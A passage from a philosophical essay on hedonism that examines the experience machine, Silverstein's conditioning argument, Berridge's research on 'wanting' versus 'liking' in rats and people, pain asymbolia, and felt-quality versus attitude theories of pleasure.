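Rowland did not let people answer that the choice makes no difference, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that people who thought it made no difference would presumably have ticked the two boxes about equally often. If so, the fact that only eight people chose the machine suggests that at most about 16 people held this view. He also asked everyone to explain their answer, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that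 it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself.

However, people who are not sure about hedonism may have a good reason to choose reality even if they think it probably makes no difference. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, discusses this as the "freebie problem", and he also wrote the Internet Encyclopedia article. Suppose that both lives contain an amount of happiness *H*, and that *p* is the probability someone gives to the view that contact with reality is good in itself. If it is good, it adds an amount *r*. The expected difference between the lives is then:

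(*H* + *p* × *r*) − *H* = *p* × *r*

Someone who is 98% sure that reality adds nothing has a *p* of 0.02. If *r* is 50, choosing the real life gives her an expected gain of 1 and no loss of happiness. She should therefore choose it, even though she is almost certain that hedonism is true.

This objection has some force against Rowland's survey, because he asked what Boris should choose. It has less force against Lin's argument, which *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) presents as a claim about which of two people has more welfare, not about which life to choose. Someone who is 98% sure of hedonism should think the two people are probably equally well off, whatever she would choose for herself. If she finds it obvious that one is better off, the small chance that hedonism is false does not explain her reaction.

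Buscicchi also argues that people show how much they value something only when they have to give up something else for it. That is right if we want to know how much reality is worth, but value hedonism is false if reality has any value in itself, however small.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that people prefer the first life because it does more good for others. We can easily remove this difference by supposing that the woman discovers a truth of no use to anyone and tells no one, while her counterpart in the machine only seems to discover one. I expect many people would still think the first woman better off. But Silverstein mentions other kinds of value that are harder to set aside. A life in a tank might be ugly, or a poor example of a human life, and still go well for the person living it. The philosopher James Griffin insists that reality would make his life better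 for him, but Silverstein observes that he gives no argument for this. We may not be able to tell which kind of value we are responding to.

### How happiness could teach people to refuse

Silverstein's main argument is about how people came to want contact with reality. He builds it on Brandt's account of conditioning and a 1989 paper by Peter Railton. According to Silverstein, Railton thinks this line of argument is strong, although Railton is not a hedonist and holds a version of the view that a person's good consists in satisfying their desires.

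According to this account, the woman first learned to care about truth because it helped her be happy. As a girl she believed a flatterer and lost her savings. She trusted the ice on a pond and fell in. When she found out the truth, she usually did better. After many such experiences she wanted to be right even when it had no practical effect, much as Mill's miser came to want coins he would never spend.

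Silverstein adds Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to get it. If the woman ever tried to live that way, the results would have discouraged her. Meanwhile her friendships and her curiosity kept making her happy, and her desire for them grew until she wanted them more than happiness. She refuses the machine, although it would make her happier, because she formed her desires in a world where losing touch with reality nearly always led to suffering.

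Silverstein draws two conclusions from her refusal. The weaker is that it is poor evidence that contact with reality is good in itself, because she would want that contact for its own sake either way. The stronger is that it supports hedonism. He thinks all our desires point towards happiness, and that this would be a mysterious coincidence unless happiness were the only thing good in itself.

Neither conclusion requires anyone to drop a desire because of its history. Silverstein thinks it is good that people want to stay in touch with reality, because in the actual world this makes them happier. So he does not need step 2 of the three-step argument. He also says the intuition against the machine remains after we explain it. If so, the desire for reality passes the survival test, at least with respect to knowledge of its origin, and the woman will have more left than the hedonic residue.

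### Testing the explanation

Silverstein and Brandt both accept that a desire can come from pleasure without being a desire for pleasure. In a passage Silverstein quotes, Brandt says that we could want "getting a piece of knowledge" or something that benefits our children. So the woman does want contact with reality, and the question is whether we can learn anything about what is good for her from how she came to want it.

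The stronger conclusion does not follow from that history. Silverstein writes that desires "point" to happiness, but happiness can cause a desire without the desire being evidence that happiness is good. Suppose every child learned arithmetic to win a teacher's praise. This would explain why they all believe that seven eights are fifty-six, but it would not show that arithmetic is about praise. Similarly, if all our desires came from happiness, conditioning would already explain why, so we would not need hedonism to explain their common origin.

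We can put this in terms of probability. Evidence supports hedonism over a rival theory only if we would expect it more strongly if hedonism were true:

P(the evidence | hedonism) / P(the evidence | the rival theory) > 1

A rival theory holds that friendship and knowledge, as well as pleasure, are good in themselves. If people learn through pleasure, and friendship and knowledge make them happy, they will come to want these things for their own sake whichever theory is true. Those desires are therefore about equally likely under hedonism and the rival theory, so the history of our desires favours neither. People may even enjoy friendship partly because it is good for them, in which case pleasure would be how they learn about other goods.

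The weaker conclusion is more plausible. If happiness would have led the woman to want reality for its own sake regardless of its worth, her wanting it is not much evidence of that worth. Nozick can reply that people want contact with reality because it is important, but he does not explain how its importance could produce the desire. Silverstein at least proposes a process that might produce it. However, discounting the refusal to enter the machine only removes an objection to hedonism. To use the same reasoning in support of hedonism, a hedonist must also explain why the history of the desire for pleasure does not count against pleasure.

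People also may not have learned to want reality in this way. Silverstein says that deception almost always ends in suffering, but a deception often hurts only when the victim discovers it. If the woman learned from painful discoveries alone, she should have come to dislike discovering that she was wrong, which can never happen in the machine. Experiences like falling through the ice support Silverstein better, because the false belief itself led to the injury. But since the truth is often painful and false comfort is often pleasant, it is not obvious that a lifetime of experience would teach anyone to love the truth more than happiness.

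Some interest in the world may be unlearned. Harlow's monkeys crawled across a box to open a window at three days old, when they had hardly had time to learn that looking out was useful. Wanting to look out of a window is much simpler than wanting one's whole life to be real, but the second desire might grow out of the first. Some evidence suggests that animals can learn to want something without having enjoyed it, so even a learned desire for reality need not have come from happiness.

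Silverstein's remaining argument is that we should not trust intuitions about a case so unlike ordinary life. People formed their desires in a world where experience usually matches reality, and in the machine it never does. The warning is reasonable, but it also applies to his own story about cigarettes. In ordinary life people usually enjoy getting what they want, and he asks us to imagine a world where they never do. If we cannot trust our reaction to the machine, we should be equally wary of our feeling that the smokers gain nothing by smoking.

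### How much must come from happiness

Silverstein holds that people desire many things besides happiness for their own sake, and desire some of them more than happiness. His argument depends on genetic hedonism about these desires. A genetic hedonist expects people to refuse the machine if they have learned to want reality strongly enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly takes his argument to depend on psychological hedonism, and objects that the machine is a counterexample to that view because most people refuse the option with more pleasure.

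The encyclopedia also suggests that pleasure partly explains the refusal. People may refuse because the thought of connecting upsets them now, as some people put off going to the dentist although they would be better off afterwards. That could well be true, but unlike Silverstein's explanation, it would apply even if people had been born wanting contact with reality, because it concerns how they feel while choosing.

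Silverstein says in a note that happiness does not have to be the only source of our desires, and that his arguments work as long as it is a major one. This is a mistake too. Suppose that nine tenths of a person's intrinsic desires came from happiness but that her desire for contact with reality was inborn. Her refusal of the machine would still be as good evidence against hedonism as before. Even for his weaker conclusion, Silverstein needs happiness to have produced this particular desire, whatever the sources of her other desires.

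His stronger conclusion requires much more, because he argues that only hedonism can explain why all our desires point towards happiness. If even one inborn desire were for something else, there would be no such fact to explain. In the body of the paper he repeatedly says "all of our desires", as this argument requires, but he gives up that claim in his note. Even if happiness were the source of every desire, conditioning would explain the pattern without hedonism.

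Surveys of people's present choices cannot easily show whether happiness produced the desire for contact with reality. In Weijers's 2018 survey of 140 people, those who had recently felt depressed and those interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept the machine, though he warned that he had tested many possible factors without correcting for their number. Silverstein might expect the link with depression if depressed people have gained less happiness from contact with reality and so learned to value it less. But depressed people also have more pleasure to gain from the machine, so they might accept it more often even if everyone were born with an equal desire for contact with reality. A better test would compare people who are equally happy now but differ greatly in how learning the truth has affected them in the past. If Silverstein is right, those who usually suffered for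 it should be more willing to connect to the machine.

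## Wanting without liking in animals and people

Silverstein's conditioning argument and step 1 of the three-step argument both assume that people learn what to want through pleasure. Since the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues at the University of Michigan have gathered evidence that wanting and pleasure depend on different brain processes. If an animal can learn to want something it has never enjoyed, then step 1 is false for at least some wants.

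Berridge puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks to separate them from their everyday senses. "Wanting", which he also calls incentive salience, is the pull of a reward, or of a cue for it, at a particular moment. For example, the smell of baking bread can make someone hungry who was not hungry a minute before. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to the reward itself, such as the pleasure of eating the bread. The two usually occur together, so it takes an experiment to tell them apart.

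### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

Psychologists often judge how much a rat enjoys food by how hard it works to get it, but that only measures "wanting". Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, measured "liking" by watching how rats react to tastes. Newborn humans make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes. Similarly, rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. The researchers ran liquid into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube, filmed its face in a mirror under the floor, and counted these reactions in slow motion. The rat got the liquid whether or not it did anything, so its willingness to work could not affect the count.

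In an intact animal, these faces reflect some evaluation of the taste. An intact rat that has felt sick after a sweet taste will gape at that taste the next time. A rat whose forebrain has been surgically disconnected from its brainstem will not, although it still makes the faces, which is why they could be taken for reflexes. Whether there is a feeling behind the evaluation depends on what pleasure is.

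### Less dopamine and more

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others, produced pleasure. Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Twelve of the rats ate nothing on their own during the 17 days after surgery, and the researchers kept them alive by feeding them through a stomach tube. Eight of the twelve had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in one of the two brain regions that mattered, and three had lost more than 99% in both.

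When sugar water ran into their mouths, these rats made as many positive faces as healthy rats did, and they made more when the solution was stronger. They could also learn to dislike a new sweet taste, and gaped at it after it had come before nausea three times. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to normal rats, also increased their positive reactions to sugar. Only three rats were in the most severely depleted group, but the less depleted rats behaved the same way.

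Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, did the reverse, using mice with a mutation that left 70% more dopamine than normal in the gaps between neurons. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, these mice left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, stopped less often and were harder to distract. But their faces showed no more pleasure than those of ordinary mice when they tasted sugar.

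*Putting desire on a budget* (2012) offers another reading of these results, that dopamine changes how hard an animal will work for food but not which food it prefers when no work is required. This fits the mice well, because running takes effort. It is less convincing for the depleted rats, which could still walk, chew and swallow but would have starved with food within reach. On either reading, pursuit changed a great deal while the pleasure reaction stayed the same.

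The forum post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) concludes from findings like these that people desire more than pleasure, but the findings don't show this. A mouse that runs harder for sugar may simply want the pleasure of sugar more, even if it gets no more pleasure than before. Psychological hedonism already requires both pleasure and a desire for it, so it is no objection that the brain produces them separately. The experiments also don't bear on step 1. Sugar was pleasant to the mice from the start, so they could have learned to run for it just as a genetic hedonist supposes.

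### The salt lever

A later experiment does bear on step 1. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson (not the Robinson who co-wrote the 1998 paper) and Berridge trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the wall, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, the rat got a squirt of salt water in its mouth, about three times as salty as the sea. After another it got sugar water, and after the third, nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

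After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers gave the rats two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt, so these rats had never been in this state. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats went to it within seconds and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, although it had only ever brought them a disgusting taste. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

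The learning rule that described the fading of a learned want, new *V* = *V* + 0.1 × (*R* − *V*), cannot produce this. Suppose each squirt of salt counts as a reward *R* of −1, and *V* starts at 0. After 50 squirts *V* is −(1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or about −0.99. It should still be −0.99 when the lever next appears, whatever state the rat is in. Even one delicious taste of salt, with an *R* of 1, would raise it only to about −0.8. Mike Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. If we leave out a term for later rewards, it is:

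"wanting" = *r* + log *κ*

Here *r* is the value the animal has learned and *κ* (kappa) represents its present bodily state. In the state in which it learned, *κ* is 1 and log *κ* is 0, so "wanting" equals the learned value. If *r* is −1 and salt hunger raises *κ* to 100, then with base-10 logarithms "wanting" becomes −1 + 2 = 1, and the rat approaches at once. But the formula describes the reversal better than it explains it, because a general rise in *κ* would have made every lever more attractive. Something must have limited the rise to the cue for salt.

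A hedonist can point out that the lever also brought pleasure. Over 80% of the rats made positive faces at it near the end of its presentation, before they had tasted any salt that day. The rats may have approached the lever because it had become pleasant, but that would not support step 1, which requires an earlier pleasure for them to have learned from, and there was none. Mike Robinson and Berridge concede that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to see a lever as attractive, though it had no such effect on the third lever.

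The rats had never been short of salt before, so even if they felt bad and wanted relief, they could not have learned that salt would help. They must have been born disposed to want saltiness when they lack sodium, and they had learned only which lever went with it. This fits Butler's view that the appetite comes before the pleasure. When the researchers let the rats taste the salt later that day, the rats made positive faces 40 times as often as on any earlier day. Several days later, with their sodium restored, they lost much of their interest in the lever.

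An origin test that removes wants that grew out of pleasure would therefore leave the rat's salt hunger, which it did not learn, and its attraction to the lever, which it learned without pleasure. Zhang and colleagues describe other experiments with consistent results, in which rats that were short of salt drank a bitter or sour liquid that had once been mixed with salt, although they had never tasted salt while short of it.

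How the brain does this is less clear. Mike Robinson and Berridge found heightened activity in dopamine-related regions when salt-hungry rats saw the lever. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in one of those regions, the nucleus accumbens, did not affect rats' appetite for salt. Whether or not dopamine is involved, the rats approached the lever before they had ever enjoyed salt.

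### Rats that seek out a painful rod

In *Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025), rats learned to want something that was not pleasant even afterwards. Their chamber contained a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser activated neurons in the rat's amygdala that the researchers had made sensitive to light. Control rats touched the rod a few times, kicked bedding at it and then kept away. The treated rats kept touching it and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. They took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than two for the control rats. When the laser was off, the treated rats took only two or three shocks.

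The evidence suggests that the rats did not put up with the shocks because the laser was pleasant. They could have had the laser without the shock by staying close to the rod and not touching it, but none of them settled for that. They were also no more attracted than the controls to a harmless rod that came with the laser. Some of the rats never poked their noses into a hole to turn the laser on, yet they were about as attracted to the shock rod as the rest. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rat that will not work for the laser might still enjoy it, just as the dopamine-depleted rats liked sugar without doing anything to get it. Earlier work partly addresses this possibility, since it found that such stimulation does not increase "liking".

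Nguyen and Berridge add that the rats may have wanted the rod, as an attractive object, without wanting the shock. The rats still flinched when it shocked them. This distinction doesn't matter for step 1, since neither the rod nor the shock had given them any evident pleasure. But the rats acquired the desire through laser stimulation of the amygdala, which is not a normal way to acquire one.

### Drugs, medicines and electrodes

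The human evidence comes mainly from addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to drug cues for months or years, without making the drug more pleasant. In a ten-year study they cite, people who became addicted to alcohol reported wanting it more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

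They also describe an experiment by Fischman in which cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and medicines for it increase dopamine signaling, so researchers can study wanting and liking in patients under both conditions. Patients rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about getting them. But up to 45% of those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, such as to gamble or shop. Some patients crave far more than their prescribed dose of another dopamine medicine, although they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

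Electrodes can have a similar effect. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a man with epilepsy who could stimulate several places in his own brain by pressing buttons. The button he pressed most gave him less pleasure than another did. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, but the memory never came, which frustrated him. He is only one patient, and he may have been pressing the button to get the memory, but even then he was seeking something other than pleasure.

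These cases show that people can want something far more than they enjoy it. They are only weak evidence against step 1, because most of these wants probably began in pleasure. The drinkers liked alcohol, and Fischman's volunteers had presumably enjoyed larger doses of cocaine. A genetic hedonist need only claim that pleasure started the want, not that it determines how strong it becomes.

Recent reviews disagree about how much such cases show. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* (2026) accepts that wanting can occur without any conscious expectation of pleasure, and *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* (2026) attributes wanting and liking to overlapping but distinct circuits. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting normally works through the value of the reward, and that the exceptions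 often involve artificial interference with dopamine. This is a fair objection to the evidence from the shock rod, the mutant mice and the Parkinson's drugs. It is a weaker objection to the salt lever experiment, because the drugs there imitated a natural deficiency. Wanting and liking also rose together in that experiment, before the rats had any pleasant experience of salt to learn from.

### Morillo and Schroeder on reward

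The philosopher Carolyn Morillo defended a view much closer to hedonism in *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990). Rats will press a lever over and over for electrical stimulation at certain places in the brain. Morillo proposed that everything people seek motivates them through an internal event like the one this stimulation produces. She called it the reward event and identified it with pleasure. On her theory, the woman who is glad of her friend's recovery finds only the reward event satisfying in itself, and the recovery matters to her because it causes that event. If the theory is right, the hedonic residue is all she ever ultimately wanted. Morillo presented it as an empirical hypothesis that later evidence could overturn.

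The dopamine experiments make it hard to say what the reward event is. If it is a release of dopamine, it is not pleasure, because the depleted rats showed normal pleasure reactions with almost no dopamine. If it is whatever produces those reactions, it can occur at full strength in an animal that makes no effort to eat. Morillo's best reply is that a healthy animal needs both pleasure to set the goal and dopamine to supply the drive, so the depleted rats' lack of effort does not show that pleasure plays no part in setting goals.

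The salt lever is also weaker evidence against Morillo's theory than against step 1. Her claim is about what moves an animal now. The rats' faces suggest that seeing the lever may have been pleasant, and that pleasure could have moved them even though they had no earlier pleasure to remember. The rats approached within seconds but made the faces near the end, which counts slightly against this explanation, but the experiment was not designed to settle whether the pleasure or the approach came first.

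Timothy Schroeder agrees with Morillo that reward is central to desire but denies that reward is pleasure. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he treats reward as a kind of learning signal that dopamine neurons carry and that strengthens whatever patterns of thought and action led to it. On his view, the woman wants her friend's recovery for its own sake, not the signal or the pleasure, and her wanting it consists in the thought of the recovery driving that signal. She will usually also be pleased and moved to help, but these are normal effects of the desire rather than the desire itself.

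If Schroeder is right, step 1 is wrong about how people learn new desires. They would learn them through reward, which pleasure often accompanies. Removing every desire learned this way would leave desires for whatever counts as a reward from birth, perhaps sweetness, warmth, and salt when the body lacks it. Pleasure need not be among these rewards.

The depleted rats are also a problem for Schroeder's theory, because they learned to dislike a sweet taste with hardly any dopamine. Berridge and Robinson concluded that animals do not need dopamine to learn about rewards. But the researchers left open whether the rats could also have learned a new liking, so Schroeder could still be right about how desires for good things arise.

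### From levers to reflective desires

*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes Berridge's "wanting", which depends on cues, from ordinary wanting, which has a goal that the person can state. A woman who wants to know the truth can say what she wants to know and why she wouldn't settle for a comforting falsehood. The rats gnawed a metal lever that had never fed them, which suggests attraction more than a plan.

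Some of the animal evidence on wants that guide a plan favours the genetic hedonist. Mike Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that salt-hungry rats in other experiments failed to do what would have got them salt until they had tasted it in their new state and found it good. Similarly, Dickinson's rat kept pursuing sugar water until it tasted some and felt sick. So the kind of wanting that most resembles a human goal seems to change only after the animal has felt pleasure or displeasure. The distinction is not sharp, since in some older studies salt-hungry rats did press harder on a lever that had been paired with salt.

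Cues do affect ordinary adults. In one study that Terry Robinson and Berridge cite, happy or angry faces shown too briefly for people to see changed how much they wanted a drink. Part of the woman's love of money may work like this, and grow stronger when she sees a banknote. If so, facts will have little effect on that part, and it may pass Brandt's survival test for the same reason the alcoholic's craving did.

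The salt lever experiment gives good reason to think that removing every want that grew out of pleasure would leave more than the desire for pleasure. But most of the remaining wants would be like the rat's. The woman might still crave salt after days without it, and feel drawn to whatever had accompanied the taste. Nobody has done a comparable experiment on the desire for friendship or the love of truth, so she may have acquired both entirely through pleasure, as the genetic hedonist says.

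## Pain that does not bother the patient, and what makes a feeling pleasant

A few people with brain damage say that they feel pain but do not appear to mind it. Their condition, pain asymbolia, suggests that pain is distinct from its unpleasantness, even though anyone with a toothache would seem to want it to stop. The contents of the hedonic residue therefore depend on what makes a feeling pleasant or unpleasant.

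### The clinical reports

Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described pain asymbolia in 1928. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) quotes Schilder and Stengel's notes on a patient who, when an examiner hurt one palm, laughed, said that it hurt, smiled, and stretched the hand out further. Another of Stengel's patients said, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* gives the number of reported cases as about 30.

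The most careful study, *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), examined six patients with damage to one side of the brain, caused by a stroke in five of them. All six were alert and cooperative and could still perceive pain. The researchers pricked and pinched them, bent their joints too far and squeezed their Achilles tendons. None pulled away or grimaced, and some laughed, but their hearts beat faster and they sweated, as other people would.

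For three of the patients, the researchers also measured the currents at which a stimulus became painful and then intolerable. On average, these patients called it painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. With so few people, that difference may mean little, but the gap between painful and intolerable was over 600% greater for the patients.

The patients were also indifferent to danger in general. Bain's *Pains that Don't Hurt* (2014) describes patients who did not react when investigators came at them with hammers and knives. One recognized a lorry's horn but did not get out of the way, and the lorry nearly ran him over. Some put their fingers into flames. Five of the six patients in the 1988 study did nothing when researchers warned them that something painful was coming.

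### Missing unpleasantness or missing concern

Nikola Grahek drew philosophers' attention to asymbolia with a 2007 book. He thought that ordinary pain combines a sensation with something that makes it unpleasant and moves people to act, and that patients with asymbolia have only the sensation. Colin Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues instead that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. As Bain interprets Klein, their pain is as unpleasant as anyone's but no longer moves them to act. Bain borrows a comparison with a burglar alarm, which on Grahek's view detects the intruder but doesn't ring, and on Klein's view rings but nobody responds.

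Grahek can explain why the patients do not flinch at a pinprick, but not why they ignore an oncoming lorry. People who cannot feel pain still try to avoid injury, so a lack of unpleasant pain does not by itself make someone indifferent to danger.

Klein can explain the lorry, because someone who does not care about his body has little reason to protect it. The pinprick is harder for him to explain. If it is as unpleasant for the patient as for anyone else, it is odd that the patient does not grimace and reports nothing unpleasant. It is also unclear why an unpleasant feeling should motivate only people who care about their bodies. The woman with the toothache may not care what happens to the tooth, because her dentist will pull it tomorrow, but she still wants the pain to stop tonight.

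Bain combines the two accounts. He thinks the patients' pain is not unpleasant because they do not care about their bodies. On his view, a pain is unpleasant when it represents damage to one's body as bad, and it can do this only if the person cares about her body. He compares this to fear. Someone who watches a rock fall towards a vase will be afraid for the vase only if she cares about it. One difficulty is that the patients still get thirsty and drink. Bain suggests, among other replies, that they may have stopped caring about damage but not about their bodies' needs. That is possible, but he has no separate evidence for two kinds of concern.

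If Bain is right, we are averse to pain only because we care about something other than feelings. A newborn that cries in the cold would already have to care about its body, much as the Stoic Cato thought, and that concern would remain after every acquired desire was removed.

### Whether the patients feel pain

Griffith and Kind doubt that asymbolia is pain. In the 1928 report, an examiner pricked a patient's hand and asked whether it hurt. She said it did, but she didn't know what it was and perhaps her heart hurt, and she touched her chest. The question was leading, and she put the pain in the wrong place. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Grahek's *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* describes patients who can tell where and when they feel pain, but this patient could not.

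Many of the patients also had trouble understanding or using language. In a 1931 report on ten patients, five recovered from asymbolia as their language recovered, and two said they remembered someone inflicting the pain but had not felt it. In a 1948 study, two patients kept saying a pin did not hurt, even when it drew blood.

Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, accept that the reports are ambiguous but think that Griffith and Kind conclude too much from them. Some patients had no language problem and did call what they felt pain. Those who never called it pain may have been unable to feel it, in which case their doctors misdiagnosed them. Duval and Klein add that even one clear case can be enough to show that one ability can exist without the other. They also mention patients on morphine, who often say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers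 them. Such patients are much more common, although they are heavily drugged when they say this.

The evidence about the brain is less clear. Berthier and colleagues found damage in or near the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, but the damage often extended into neighbouring areas. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who had lost much of the insula on both sides and still minded pain. It also notes that nobody had replicated their 1988 finding. This weakens claims about where in the brain unpleasantness arises more than it weakens the patients' own reports. A person can probably have something very like pain without minding it, but the reports are too few and too confused to show exactly what is missing.

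### Pleasure as a felt quality

Two main kinds of theory explain what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. Felt-quality theories explain it by how the experience feels, and attitude theories by whether the person likes or wants the experience while having it. Both kinds fit Grahek's account, since the patients could lack either a nasty feeling or a dislike of what they feel. Klein's account, as Bain interprets it, is harder to reconcile with an attitude theory. If a patient's pain is unpleasant even though he has no wish to be rid of it, such a wish cannot be what makes it unpleasant.

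C. D. Broad (1930) thought all pleasures share a character that "we cannot define but are perfectly acquainted with". Philosophers often call this hedonic tone. Its defenders disagree about how alike pleasures have to be. Bramble (2013), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, holds that every pleasant experience contains a distinctive kind of feeling. Aaron Smuts says simply that pleasures feel good. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, defends a special "feeling tone". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes this to be a general character that can vary between pleasures, somewhat as red and blue things are all coloured. Ivar Labukt thinks there are several pleasant qualities, and that an experience is a pleasure if it has any one of them. The encyclopedia also lists Ben Bradley among those who take pleasures to be feelings.

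The usual objection is that pleasures feel too different to share one quality. Sidgwick could find nothing common to coarse enjoyments and refined ones except that people find them desirable. Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, describes a man on a beach who enjoys the smell of the sea air and the warmth of the sun. The two sensations seem to him to have nothing in common. Feldman writes of the supposed feeling of pleasure itself that "there simply is no such feeling".

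Eden Lin replied in 2020 that Feldman is comparing the wrong things. The smell and the warmth are different sensations, but enjoying each also involves a pleasantness distinct from the sensation, and this pleasantness could be the same in both. Shelly Kagan had earlier suggested that pleasantness might be like the volume of a sound. A tinkling bell and a honking horn sound different, and loudness is not a separate ingredient in either sound, but anyone can rank them by loudness.

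These replies show that very different pleasures could share a quality, but not that they do. Roger Crisp changed his mind about this. In a 2003 draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, he discussed Kagan's analogy and concluded that people can hear that two sounds are equally loud but cannot find any such common property in pleasant experiences, so he adopted an attitude theory. In the version published three years later, he defended a common feeling tone.

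Labukt's theory avoids the objection most easily, because it does not require pleasures to feel alike. But he then has to explain why several different qualities all count as pleasant. If the only answer is that people like them, his theory becomes an attitude theory.

### Pleasure as something liked or wanted

Derek Parfit wrote in 1984, "What pains and pleasures have in common are their relations to our desires." Fred Feldman thinks a sensation is a pleasure because the person is pleased to be having it, an attitude he does not reduce to desire or anything else. His example is the taste of salted peanuts.

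*Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) reduces pleasure to desire. On this theory, at any given time, a person is pleased that something is so if and only if she wants it to be so for its own sake and believes that it is. The belief need not be true. Al Gore, for example, was pleased for a while about winning an election he had not won.

Heathwood responds to several apparent counterexamples. As an adult, he wanted a sugary cereal that he had loved as a child, but when he got it he found it horribly sweet. He answers that he stopped wanting the taste as soon as he had it, so the desire and the belief never overlapped. When his wife unexpectedly massaged his shoulders, he enjoyed it although he had not wanted it beforehand, because he wanted the sensations as soon as he felt them. He also wants to be flossing his teeth while he does it, but takes no pleasure in it. He wants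 to floss only for the sake of his teeth, so this is not an intrinsic desire. The rats that kept returning to an electrified rod are a harder case, unless Heathwood can say that being drawn to something is different from desiring it.

In his 2013 survey, Heathwood supports attitude theories by imagining a creature that has the supposed feeling of pain but is not bothered by anything. It is hard to believe that such a creature is in pain. A felt-quality theorist can say that asymbolic patients, who may look like real examples of this creature, lack the feeling that makes pain unpleasant. So their indifference does not show that unpleasantness depends on an attitude.

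*The dilemma for attitude theories of pleasure* raises a problem for the view that an experience is pleasant because the person likes it. If liking an experience does not feel like anything, two people's experiences could feel exactly the same even though one person is in agony and the other is enjoying herself. If liking does have a feel of its own, pleasures may have a felt quality in common, and attitude theorists lose their main objection to felt-quality theories. Feldman accepts that being pleased need not feel like anything, but it is hard to believe that agony and bliss could feel the same.

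Heathwood explains pleasure in terms of a positive attitude. In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) reverses this and uses pleasure to explain what makes an attitude positive. On Pallies's view, whatever a person takes pleasure in is good for her, so a friend's recovery could itself be good for someone who is glad about it. In a conference talk, Andrew Moore (2026) examined how the choice between the two kinds of theory affects arguments for and against hedonism.

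### What is left of a pleasure without the desire

Suppose the woman with the toothache is feeling better and is lying in a warm bath when her sick friend calls to say she is recovering. The news gives the woman 8 units of pleasure and the warm water gives her 3. She learned to care about her friend but was born liking warmth. If an origin test then removes her concern for her friend, she will get 3 units of pleasure instead of 11 the next time she hears such news in the bath. Butler's objection would lead us to expect this loss whatever pleasure is.

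However, the theories disagree about what she has lost. If pleasure is a felt quality, her concern for her friend was only the cause of her delight. A drug could in principle give her the same 8 units while she remained indifferent to her friend. The hedonist can also say that she still wants that quality, wherever it comes from, without mentioning any other desire.

On Heathwood's theory, wanting her friend to recover was part of her delight. No drug could give that delight back unless it also made her want the recovery again. The theory also makes it hard to say what the hedonic residue is. The bath is pleasant because she wants the feeling of warmth while she has it, but that is a desire for warmth. A desire for pleasure as such would be a desire to want things and believe that she has them, and a newborn probably doesn't want anything so complicated. Removing her acquired desires would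 leave inborn desires for particular things, such as warmth, sweetness and an end to toothache. These need not all be desires for feelings. If she was born curious, she would also keep her desire to see what is outside the window, and would be pleased when she saw it.

Heathwood's theory is also a problem for step 1 of the three-step argument, the claim that people acquired all their desires, except those for pleasure or relief, through pleasure. If every pleasure includes a desire, so does a baby's first pleasure, and the baby cannot have learned that desire from an earlier pleasure. The hedonist can avoid this problem by counting the baby's desire for warmth as a desire for pleasure, but then he has to say which other desires count as desires for pleasure.

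He might exempt every desire that is part of a pleasure. But this would exempt a miser's desire for the coins he believes he has, and the woman's concern for her friend while she believes that her friend is recovering. She would have to stop caring about her friend whenever she believed that her friend was not recovering.

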